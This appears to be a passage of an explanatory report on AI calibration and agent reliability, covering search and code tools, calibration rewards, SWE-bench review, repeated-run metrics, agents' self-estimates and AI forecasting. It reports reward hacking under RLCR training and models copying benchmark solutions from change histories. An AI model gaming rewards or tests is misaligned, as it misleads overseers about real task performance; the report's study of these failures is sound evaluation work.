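| Natural Questions, search | 15.5% | 34.3% | 43.1% | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA, search | 18.7% | 22.4% | 27.4% | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024, code | 12.2% | 4.4% | 18.2% | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025, code | 15.7% | 5.8% | 19.8% | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
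| MATH-500, code | 63.4% | 48.6% | 77.0% | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Confidence in wrong answers rose with search and fell with code execution, and the differences between no tool and trained tool use were statistically significant. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each tool gives. A faulty program often stops with an error message, but a search nearly always returns something, and the model may treat having searched as a reason to trust its answer.

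### More confident errors but a smaller gap

These results don't show that search made the model more overconfident overall. Let a be its accuracy, r its average confidence on right answers and w its average confidence on wrong ones. Then

overconfidence = a × r + (1 − a) × w − a

The study gives w only for the questions that the model missed in every setup, so this calculation assumes that those are typical of all its wrong answers. For Natural Questions, the formula gives

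no tool: 0.155r + 0.845 × 0.879 − 0.155 = 0.588 + 0.155r

trained to search: 0.431r + 0.569 × 0.948 − 0.431 = 0.108 + 0.431r

The model's confidence on right answers, r, lies between 0 and 1, so the gap was at least 0.588 without search and at most 0.539 with it. The gap therefore narrowed whatever the value of r. If the model was equally confident in right and wrong answers, the gap fell from 0.724 to 0.517. The trained agent's measured ECE was 0.528, close to that estimate.

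Results on the other tests were mixed. Under the same assumption of equal confidence, the gap on HotpotQA grew slightly, from 0.672 to 0.693, because accuracy rose by less than 9 points. On MATH-500, the gap fell from 0.337 to 0.120 after training but rose to 0.427 when the model was only prompted to use code. With prompting alone, the model was less confident in its errors but made many more of them.

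Lower confidence on errors helps a user only if confidence on right answers stays higher. The trained code agent had an AUROC of 0.489 on AIME 2024, no better than chance. The trained search agent had an AUROC of 0.600 on Natural Questions. The study doesn't report an AUROC for the model without tools, so we can't tell from it whether either tool made errors harder to spot.

The comparison also changes the task along with the tool, since the model searched for facts and wrote code for mathematics. Its confidence on wrong mathematics answers started at about 0.97, so it had far more room to fall than to rise. The two agents also had different training procedures. A better test would give each model both tools on the same questions, and would use models much larger than 3 billion parameters.

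### Larger models with web search

OpenAI's BrowseComp (2025) is the usual source for the claim that browsing worsens calibration. It contains 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web but easy to check. *BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon and colleagues, 2025), a Chinese counterpart with 289 questions, reports the same trend. For example, DeepSeek-R1's calibration error rose from 59% without search to 65% with it.

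In that example, accuracy fell from 23.2% to 7.6%. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence also fell, from about 82% to 73%, so the example doesn't show that search raised the model's confidence. DeepSeek's product ran only one round of search per question. OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches repeatedly, had the highest accuracy of any system in the test (42.9%) and the lowest calibration error (9%).

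*Look It Up* (2025) tested GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without web search. Search improved overall accuracy but worsened calibration. Every model's expected calibration error (ECE) and Brier score rose to between 1.7 and 2.8 times the value without search. With search, GPT-5-mini and Haiku had Brier scores above 0.25, which is worse than if they had given 50% confidence for every answer. *TimeSeek* (2026), however, cites a 2025 study by Lacombe and colleagues in which search improved calibration on general questions.

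The quality of the search explains some of the variation. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 830 of OpenAI's questions, using a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Replacing a keyword search engine with a better one reduced calibration error from 13.5% to 9.1% for GPT-5 and from 69.0% to 54.7% for GPT-4.1, but increased it from 12.6% to 16.8% for o3. The small agent Xuan and colleagues trained is a clearer example. On SimpleQA-verified, a cleaned set of short factual questions, it was right 34.8% of the time with the old copy of Wikipedia and had an ECE of 0.610. With live web search it was right 76.2% of the time, so its average confidence could exceed its accuracy by at most 24 points.

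A more accurate agent can be worse calibrated, however. *K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 300 questions about Korea, with up to ten searches each. GPT-5.5 was right 45.7% of the time and had a calibration error of 31.9%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro was right 30.0% of the time and had an error of 17.7%. Neither this test nor the one by Chen and colleagues included a condition without search, so the results can be used to compare agents and search engines but not to isolate the effect of searching.

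Even badly overconfident agents can give confidence scores that usefully rank their answers. In *BrowseConf* (2025), answers with 90 to 94% confidence were right at most 53% of the time, depending on the model. But accuracy was close to zero for answers below 70% confidence and more than twice the overall average for those above 95%. An operator could correct much of the overconfidence using results from held-out questions.

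### A reward that keeps the agent trying

Xuan and colleagues also tried to train search agents to report more accurate confidence. They started from RLCR, which gives 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the stated confidence. Under RLCR, any answer given at 0% confidence earns zero, whether it is right or wrong. An agent that has a 10% chance of answering correctly and reports 10% confidence earns 0.1² = 0.01 on average, so it loses almost nothing by giving up and writing any answer at 0%.

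Their alternative, the margin-separated calibration reward, is

right answer: R = 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − c)²)

wrong answer: R = −β₂c²

where c is the stated confidence and β₁ and β₂ are positive. A right answer earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0, so the agent always gains from finding the right answer, however unsure it is. With both weights set to 1, an honest agent with chance p of being right earns p + p² on average. That is 0.11 for the hard question, eleven times what RLCR pays.

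The weights β₁ and β₂ must be equal for honestly reporting p to maximize expected reward. Otherwise, the confidence that maximizes it is pβ₁/(pβ₁ + (1 − p)β₂), which differs from p unless p is 0 or 1.

The researchers also tested a version of RLCR that gives the squared error a weight of one third. It too pays every right answer more than any wrong one, since a right answer earns at least two thirds. In fact, the margin-separated reward with both weights at one half is exactly 1.5 times this one. These are the results for the 3-billion-parameter model, which trained on Natural Questions and HotpotQA but not on SimpleQA-verified:

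| Reward | Natural Questions: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | SimpleQA-verified: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 43.1% | 0.528 | 0.600 | 34.8% | 0.610 | 0.702 |
| RLCR | 22.3% | 0.091 | 0.941 | 21.2% | 0.027 | 0.983 |
| RLCR, error weighted by one third | 44.5% | 0.307 | 0.677 | 35.8% | 0.203 | 0.740 |
| Margin-separated | 45.5% | 0.303 | 0.699 | 36.6% | 0.192 | 0.763 |

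The margin-separated reward maintained accuracy and cut calibration error by about 40% on Natural Questions. The agent's Brier score there was still 0.303, again worse than the 0.25 it would get by always giving 50% confidence. The reward also helped the code agent, whose ECE fell from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500 but only from 0.692 to 0.573 on AIME 2024.

RLCR halved accuracy on Natural Questions, which the researchers regard as reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing the task. Its scores are consistent with an agent that almost always gave its confidence as 0% or 100%. On Natural Questions, it would have given 100% for about 31% of the questions and been right on about 71% of those. On SimpleQA-verified, the figures would be 24% and 89%. A service that can cheaply refer questions to someone else might still prefer this agent, because most of its wrong answers would be marked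 0%, but the service couldn't take "100%" literally.

### What a successful run proves

A program can run without an error and still solve the wrong problem. Suppose a parent writes that a child weighs 44, meaning pounds, and the assistant's code multiplies 44 by 15 mg per kg and returns a paracetamol dose of 660 mg. The child weighs 20 kg and should get 300 mg. Rerunning the program would return the same dose, and an assistant that treats a clean run as confirmation would become more confident in a dangerous answer.

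Models can also use code to find evidence. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested models from six companies on 41 questions about invented financial documents, giving them Python and file-search tools. Adding irrelevant documents to the folder lowered accuracy by 4 to 18 points, even though the models made 1.6 to 3.2 times as many tool calls. A script can run without error whether it opens the current contract or an outdated one. Sánchez also reports that the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. The work is a preprint by one author at a company, and several of its conclusions depend on the grader.

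### Code that passes the tests

Tests check whether a program runs and whether its output is what the programmer wants, but they cover only the requirements that somebody thought to include. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measures how much tests leave out. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers (the people who decide which changes a software project accepts) from three projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 of the benchmark's tasks, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

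The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% approval scores 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Across all tasks, the models scored 24 points lower with maintainers than with the automatic tests.

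Maintainers rejected some changes over style or the project's coding standards. They rejected others because the change broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem, even though it had passed the tests. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to acceptable. The models' scores were again about half their test scores, so fussiness over final details doesn't explain the gap.

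The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer could normally respond to comments. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems and doesn't claim that the models are incapable of acceptable work. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the size of the gap may have changed since then. The maintainers also worked without the projects' usual automatic checks and may have recognized some of the old human-written changes.

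METR didn't ask the agents for their confidence, but its results affect how that confidence should be measured. Suppose an agent is 95% confident in every change, and 95% of its changes pass the tests. It is perfectly calibrated about passing tests, but if maintainers would accept only half of the passing changes, it is overconfident by about 47 points about whether its work is acceptable. Agents also overestimate how often their changes pass. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), they predicted pass rates of 61 to 77%, while the actual rates were 22 to 35%. A software team that wants to use an agent's confidence to decide which changes need review should compare it with its own reviewers' decisions, because a correction fitted to test results would leave the 95% in this example unchanged.

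## Agents on long tasks

An agent that completes a job once may fail at the same job the next time. Suppose the health service lets its assistant book appointments as an agent. If a booking takes 20 steps and each goes right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the agent completes it 82% of the time.

In practice, an agent's steps are not independent, because it may notice a mistake and repair it, or build on the mistake and make things worse. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on agents' failures and concludes that failures compound nonlinearly as tasks get longer, and that an agent's success on individual sub-tasks poorly predicts whether it will finish the whole job. The health service therefore has to test complete bookings and run each one more than once.

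### Eight runs of the same task

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, describe three measures for repeated runs. The average success rate, also called pass@1, is the chance that a single run succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds. Pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced with the benchmark τ-bench in 2024, is the chance that all k runs succeed. If pᵢ is the chance of success on task i and there are M tasks, then

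pass^k = (1/M) × Σ pᵢᵏ

Three agents with the same average can have very different values of pass^8:

| Chance of success | Average | Pass@8 | Pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 90% | almost 100% | 43% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the other half | 90% | almost 100% | 58% |
| 100% on nine tenths of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds at a task in all of k independent attempts, averaged over tasks. For a given average success rate, it is lowest when every task has the same chance of success. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on every task, pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. If it always succeeds on half the tasks and has an 80% chance on the rest, its average is still 90%, but pass^8 is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8⁸, or about 0.58.

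A patient who brings one randomly chosen task to any of these agents has a 90% chance of success. The chance that eight different patients with randomly chosen tasks all succeed is also the same for all three agents, at 43%. The agents differ in where their failures occur. The health service could have its staff handle the tasks that the third agent always fails, but it can't single out tasks in this way for the first agent, because any booking may fail. Pass^k distinguishes these situations, but the average success rate doesn't.

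If a task succeeds in c of n runs, the unbiased estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose k of the successful runs divided by the number of ways to choose k of all the runs. For nine successes in ten runs, the estimate of pass^8 is 9/45, or 0.20. Raising the observed success rate of 0.9 to the eighth power gives 0.43, but that method overstates pass^k on average. An evaluator with only five runs of each task can't estimate pass^8 without further assumptions.

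More runs also don't remove all the uncertainty about an agent's average. Milletarì and Kundu split it into two parts:

standard error = √((B + W/N) / M)

B is the variance of the true success rates across tasks, W is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), N is the number of runs per task and M is the number of tasks. With 26 tasks and five runs of each, the first agent's average has a standard error of 2.6 points, which more runs would reduce. The third agent's standard error is 5.9 points regardless of the number of runs, because all of it comes from the choice of tasks. Milletarì and Kundu add that more runs can't correct for a set of tasks that doesn't represent the ones the agent will meet.

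### Repeated runs, reworded requests and failing tools

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton made the broadest comparison of agents of this kind. They tested 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku in early 2024 to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2026. One of their two benchmarks, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The other, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer, follows the airline's rules and changes bookings in a database, and it succeeds only if the database ends in the right state. Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used the other 26.

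Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. It also attempted five rewordings of each task, which GPT-4o wrote in the style of a hurried user, with typing errors and abbreviations. In a third test, the researchers injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into 20% of tool calls. In a fourth, they changed the format of the data, for example from a 24-hour to a 12-hour clock. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100.

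Their consistency score for T tasks is

C = (1/T) × Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

where p̂ₜ is the share of runs of task t that succeeded. A task that succeeds in all five runs, or in none, contributes 1. One that succeeds in four runs contributes (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and one that succeeds in three contributes 0.04. An agent that succeeds four times out of five on every task therefore has an accuracy of 80% and a consistency of 0.36. An agent that always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest has the same accuracy and a consistency of 1.

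The formula is generous when there are few runs. An agent that succeeds or fails by the toss of a coin has a true consistency of zero, but over five runs its score averages 0.2. The score also depends on accuracy more than the researchers' description of their measures as independent of it implies. It can't be lower than (2a − 1)², where a is the overall accuracy, so the minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy and 0.81 at 95%. (Readers found a mistake in the consistency calculation in an earlier preprint, so scores quoted from that version may differ.)

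### Small gains over two years

One measure of reliability combines consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Across models released over 24 months, it rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both. The measure excludes rule violations because an average could hide a rare disaster. The newest models broke far fewer of the airline's rules in τ-bench, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

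No model was very consistent in whether it succeeded from one run to the next. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways. The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it, which removes the deliberate randomness from the choice of words. An operator who uses a higher temperature to improve accuracy may get less consistent results.

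Calibration improved clearly in recent models, and the Claude models did best. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

The detailed charts for τ-bench are less encouraging than that summary. All the agents were severely overconfident there, and the newer Claude models had improved only modestly. Dropping the tasks with the lowest confidence raised accuracy no more than dropping tasks at random, except for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, where it did modestly better. On GAIA, Opus 4.7 was underconfident.

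### Why tool faults looked harmless

Most agents did nearly as well with faulty tools as with working ones, but rewording the request lowered some agents' accuracy considerably, especially on GAIA. The researchers call this counterintuitive, since a failing tool seems a more serious problem than a differently worded request. The design of the fault test partly explains the result. In the published pseudocode, the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times before the agent sees an error, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery. The chance that all three retries fail is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 10%. Only about 2% of all tool calls return an error to the agent, so an agent that makes 20 calls has roughly a two-in-three chance of seeing no errors. The test shows that agents cope with rare faults, but it is little evidence of how they would handle an outage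 at the airline.

The rewording test has weaknesses too. Its protocol discards rewordings shorter than ten characters but describes no check that the rest keep their meaning. One published example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewording of it mentions France and asks about Paris, which does two of the agent's steps for it. Other rewordings may have made tasks harder by leaving something out. The difference between the benchmarks is still plausible. An airline agent has only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading often leads to the same booking. On GAIA, a slight misreading can lead the agent to a different web search and affect everything that follows.

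Two benchmarks are also a narrow sample of the work that agents do, and the researchers used only one scaffold for each. The scaffold, the software that supplies the model's tools and carries out its actions, can matter as much as the model. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 39 tasks from CORE-Bench, where the agent has to reproduce a published result from the paper's code and data. GPT-5.4 completed 94.9% of the tasks in OpenAI's Codex scaffold and 51.3% in another. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 82.1% in each of two scaffolds, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. A reliability score therefore applies only to the combination of model and scaffold that was tested, and a health service that changes either one has to test again.

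### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

Two agents with the same accuracy, if it is below 100%, can still differ in whether their failures are predictable, so it is useful to measure reliability separately. This measure might become unnecessary if models keep improving, since Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent with 100% accuracy is also perfectly consistent. But they argue that current agents are far from that on realistic tasks, and that researchers will keep writing harder ones.

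Nadgir and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the Princeton study, ran five OpenAI models in Codex, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, five more times each on CORE-Bench. The runs succeeded 93% of the time, and the more accurate agents were also more consistent. This supports the objection at high accuracy, but five agents are a small sample. Part of the link also follows from the Princeton formula for consistency, which can't give a value below 0.74 when accuracy is 93%.

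The agents reported an average confidence of only 32.1%, and none of the five had confidence that separated its successes from its failures better than chance. Agents were less confident when more of their commands had failed, but the number of failed commands was unrelated to whether they got the right result. An agent that finds the cause of an error and fixes it is doing the job well. The question that Rabanser and colleagues used may make this worse, because it asks the agent to consider whether it met any errors.

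A more capable agent can therefore be more consistent without its confidence being more useful. A health service that acted only on results above 80% confidence would send nearly all of this agent's correct work to its staff.

### Predictions before, during and after the work

On harder tasks, agents are overconfident instead. As noted earlier, the coding agents in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* predicted far more success than they had. They worked on 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro. The tasks required changing 107 lines across four files on average. For each task, one agent wrote the fix and a second agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance the fix would succeed. The second agent could read files but not run the code.

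The researchers asked for this estimate at several points. Before the work, the estimating agent saw only the task and the project's code. During the work, it also saw what the coding agent had done so far. Afterwards, it saw the finished fix, and in one variant it also had to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

| Average estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
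| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |

GPT-5.2-Codex, for example, predicted a 73% success rate after doing the work but achieved 35%. The estimates fell as the work went on, then jumped once there was a finished fix. A drop in confidence would not have been a useful signal to call in a person here, because average confidence at each stage differed by no more than about 5 percentage points between runs that went on to succeed and runs that went on to fail. Claude's confidence fell slightly more, on average, in the runs that succeeded.

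*Last Step Matters* (2026) reports a similar problem on long web searches. The open model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded 31% of the time, but its average confidence was 77% halfway through and fell to 65% by the end, still about twice its success rate.

Seeing the finished fix didn't help the coding agents pick out failures. The AUROC before and after the work was 0.62 and 0.58 for GPT, 0.53 and 0.51 for Gemini, and 0.64 and 0.55 for Claude. With 100 tasks these differences could be chance, and GPT's 0.62 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.50 to 0.75. Still, the lack of visible improvement is surprising, since the agents had more information after the work. The researchers suspect that a plausible fix makes the reviewing agent more confident. In one task, which required adding a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the estimating agent gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because the exact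 name of a setting would be hard to find. It gave 82% after reading a tidy-looking fix that turned out to fail.

A team would have predicted an agent's results better from its overall success rate than from its own estimates. Always predicting GPT's actual success rate of 35% gives a Brier score of 0.23, while GPT's estimates scored 0.31 at best across the three main conditions (before, after, and after looking for bugs). The corresponding scores are 0.20 and 0.26 for Claude, and 0.17 and 0.51 for Gemini. A few dozen checked tasks would give the team a fair idea of an agent's success rate.

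Asking a second model is not much of a safeguard either. Before the work, all three models gave estimates on the same side of 50% for 87 of the 100 tasks, and they were wrong in 87% of those cases. The overconfidence doesn't come only from models favouring their own work. GPT rated its own fixes higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's higher than its own, and both were overconfident about both sets of fixes.

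Training might help, but the rewards described earlier mostly concern a single answer. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that RLCR and related methods do not train an agent to predict whether a long task will succeed.

### What happens when the reviewer looks for bugs

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered all three models' overconfidence. It could have done so in two ways. The reviewer might find real bugs, in which case its confidence should fall more on fixes that fail. Or the instruction might simply make it more cautious about everything. The researchers compared the two kinds of fix to find out:

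| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in confidence on fixes that passed | 11 points | 5 points | 8 points |
| Fall in confidence on fixes that failed | 12 points | 18 points | 16 points |
| AUROC, ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC, looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Gemini and Claude became more doubtful mainly about work that was flawed. One task required a library catalogue to return an extra identifier, and the attempted fix failed. An ordinary reviewer had seen a sensible one-line addition and given it an 85% chance of working. The reviewer looking for bugs followed the data further, found that a later function would drop the new field, and gave it 25%.

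GPT lowered its estimates almost equally for good and bad fixes, so its calibration improved but its ability to tell them apart did not. Platt scaling, the simple correction described earlier, improved calibration more, giving an ECE of 0.01, compared with 0.30 from the bug search. A constant estimate of 35% would have an ECE of zero. Nobody has shown why GPT responded differently.

The differences for Gemini and Claude are not statistically significant (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09), so the explanation is tentative for them too. The bug search also cost more, at $0.52 per task instead of $0.23. A team could test the bug search cheaply by running both kinds of review on fixes whose outcomes it already knows. If the bug search lowers confidence equally in good and bad fixes, a correction fitted to past results will work as well for less money.

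### How much of the gap comes from broken tasks

These findings depend on SWE-bench Pro marking fixes correctly, which OpenAI's July 2026 audit gives reason to doubt. Of the 731 public tasks, an automated review with a final human check found 200 broken (27%), and experienced engineers found 249 (34%). The earlier estimate of about 30% lies between the two. Tests that reject good fixes make an agent look more overconfident than it is, as errors in an answer key do.

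If 30 of the 100 tasks were impossible to pass, all of GPT's 35 successes would have come from the other 70, a success rate of 50%. If its average confidence on those 70 was still 73%, the gap between confidence and success would be 23 points instead of 38. Under the same assumptions, Gemini's gap would fall from 55 points to 46, and Claude's from 34 to 22.

This assumes that the sample of 100 had about the same share of broken tasks as the whole benchmark, which is reasonable for a random sample, give or take 8 points. It also assumes that confidence was the same on broken and sound tasks. If GPT's confidence averaged only 60% on the broken tasks because some were vague, it must have averaged about 79% on the sound ones, and the gap there would be 29 points.

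The weakest assumption is that nobody can pass a broken task. Models have reached 80.3% on the public set, which would be impossible if they couldn't pass 30% of its tasks. For 9.4% of the benchmark, engineers chose as the main fault tests that check too little, which incomplete fixes can pass. An agent may also guess what an over-strict test requires, or remember it from training. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* also reports that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories, which led the testing company Artificial Analysis to drop the benchmark.

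*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post about one person's audit of the whole set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks lower, at 15 to 24%. These are the results for GPT at different shares, with its confidence held at 73%:

| Impossible tasks out of 100 | Success on the rest | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 38 points |
| 15 | 41% | 32 points |
| 20 | 44% | 29 points |
| 24 | 46% | 27 points |
| 30 | 50% | 23 points |
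| 52 | 73% | 0 points |

One model legitimately passes 80.3% of the tasks, so at most about 20% can be impossible, and 29 points is a better estimate of the overconfidence than 23. Even 29 may be too low, because weak tests can count incomplete fixes as successes. If 5 of GPT's 35 successes were incomplete, the gap would be wider. More than half of the tasks would have to be impossible for the overconfidence to disappear, and neither audit's figure is close to that.

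Broken tasks also lower measured discrimination, because they add failures unrelated to the quality of the fix. The effect is small here, since if the 30 impossible tasks were otherwise like the rest, GPT's AUROC of 0.58 after the work would correspond to about 0.60 on the sound tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues scored the same agents on the original τ-bench and on a corrected version that leaves out 24 faulty tasks. Without those tasks, accuracy rose for all the agents, and calibration improved more than the other reliability measures. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve, which makes sense because an agent can fail a faulty task the same way every time. Some of the improvement may have come from removing tasks that were hard as well as faulty. The comparison is still good evidence that marking errors make agents look more overconfident than they are, though the agents remained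 overconfident on the remaining 26 tasks.

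## Forecasts of events that have not happened yet

Forecasting is a good way to check a model's confidence outside fixed benchmarks. The model can't have seen the answers during training, because they don't exist yet. It gives a probability, which can be checked once the outcome is known. The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) cites resistance to contamination as a reason for FutureEval, its continuously updated forecasting benchmark for AI.

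### One question from wording to score

A typical FutureEval question from spring 2026 asked whether OpenAI would file an initial registration statement with the US securities regulator, a step toward selling shares to the public, before 15 March 2026. The question names a document and a deadline, so there should be little dispute about the answer.

Metaculus ran 65 bots with the same prompt on questions about events that had not happened yet. The best one used GPT-5.1, which received a summary of recent articles gathered by the news service AskNews, along with the question's background, its exact resolution criteria and the date. A poor search can make such a forecast less accurate. The prompt contained instructions to write down how much time was left, what would happen if nothing changed, and one scenario for each answer. It also included a reminder that the world usually changes slowly.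 The model ended its reply with a probability.

Suppose the bot wrote 4%. A simpler forecast would ignore the news and use the base rate, the share of similar cases in which the event happens. If 10% of comparable companies file in a period of that length, the base-rate forecast is 10%. These are the Brier scores for each outcome:

| Outcome | Bot, 4% | Base rate, 10% |
|---|---|---|
| No filing | 0.0016 | 0.0100 |
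| Filing | 0.9216 | 0.8100 |

One question is far too few to tell which forecast was better. Even if 4% is exactly right, the bot's expected advantage is only 0.0036 per question. That advantage would reach twice its standard error only after about 170 independent questions of this kind.

The base rate also determines what counts as a good score. A forecaster who always gives the correct base rate b has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for coin flips and 0.0475 for events with a 5% chance. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical test with 50 questions of each kind. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but knows only the base rate for the coin flips scores 0.125 overall. One who knows only the base rate for the rare events but scores 0.15 on the coin flips gets about 0.10 overall, which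 is better because lower Brier scores are better. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which tested models on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, therefore reports the models' scores against a baseline.

### How ForecastBench works

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is the main ongoing comparison of forecasts by models and people. It uses two kinds of questions. Market questions come from prediction markets and similar forecasting sites. In a prediction market, people bet on events, and the price serves as a crowd forecast. Dataset questions are generated by software from templates. An example is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date. The dates range from a week to ten years ahead. New question sets come out every two weeks.

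For the human comparison in July 2024, 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) answered questions from a set of 200. The superforecasters had nine days, and about halfway through they could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The benchmark uses each group's median forecast.

| Forecaster, 2024 | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.096 |
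| General public | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with crowd forecasts | 0.122 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with crowd forecasts and news | 0.127 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with neither | 0.136 |

The best model of 2024 was therefore about as good as a survey of ordinary people.

### The 2026 standings

By July 2026 AI systems had closed the gap to the superforecasters, according to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark. The top AI system, from Cassi AI, had accuracy statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' (p = 0.41). Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from them in accuracy (p = 0.14 to 0.16). On market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters, which no AI had done before.

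The leaderboard converts an adjusted Brier score B into an index, (1 − √B) × 100, on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always answers 50% scores 50. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis with published code, gives Cassi's score on market questions on 11 August as 76.6 and the superforecasters' as 75.6.

The superforecasters and Cassi never answered the same questions, so comparing them depends on an adjustment for difficulty. For each market question, the benchmark subtracts the squared error of the market price from the forecaster's squared error. On their 57 resolved market questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market price had a score of 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. Cassi's adjusted score is −0.0220, with a 95% interval from −0.0403 to −0.0055. The difference between the two adjusted scores is 0.0047, which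 is well within the margin of error.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts date from 2024. The company has an obvious commercial interest, but the Forecasting Research Institute concedes that its extrapolation becomes less reliable over time and plans a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Index values from different dates aren't comparable either. The superforecasters' market index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, though they had not changed a forecast, because the conversion depends on how hard the current pool of questions is. These results are best read as parity between the AI systems and superforecasters, and they don't establish an AI lead.

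### An AI wins the Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that Jeffrey Liang of Texas built the winner in under 150 hours, for a couple of thousand dollars. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. The article doesn't give the number of questions or the winning margin, so readers can't judge from it how much of the win was luck.

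Luck matters a great deal in a contest with hundreds of entrants. Suppose 20 questions all depend on one election with even odds. An honest forecaster answers 50% on every question and scores 0.25. If two gamblers give 100% to opposite results, one of them gets a perfect score of 0 and beats the honest forecaster, even though the gamblers' average score of 0.5 is worse. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest who said he had structured his answers to maximize his chance of winning. There is no sign that Liang's bot did this, and it was also leading a separate competition for AIs, which makes pure luck less likely.

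The scoring also rewarded entrants who were closest to the truth for longest, which presumably favours a bot that can update its forecasts at any hour. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, called earlier AI successes in these tournaments "exhibition results".

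In FutureEval's spring tournament, Metaculus compared the combined forecasts of ten professional forecasters with those of the top bots on 99 questions. It chose the bots by their results on other questions and hid the professionals' forecasts from them. The bot team scored −1.25 (95% interval −4.87 to 2.37), on a scale where zero means equal accuracy and a negative score means the bots did worse. It had scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Nine of the ten professionals still finished with more points individually than any bot.

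### A good score can hide poor calibration

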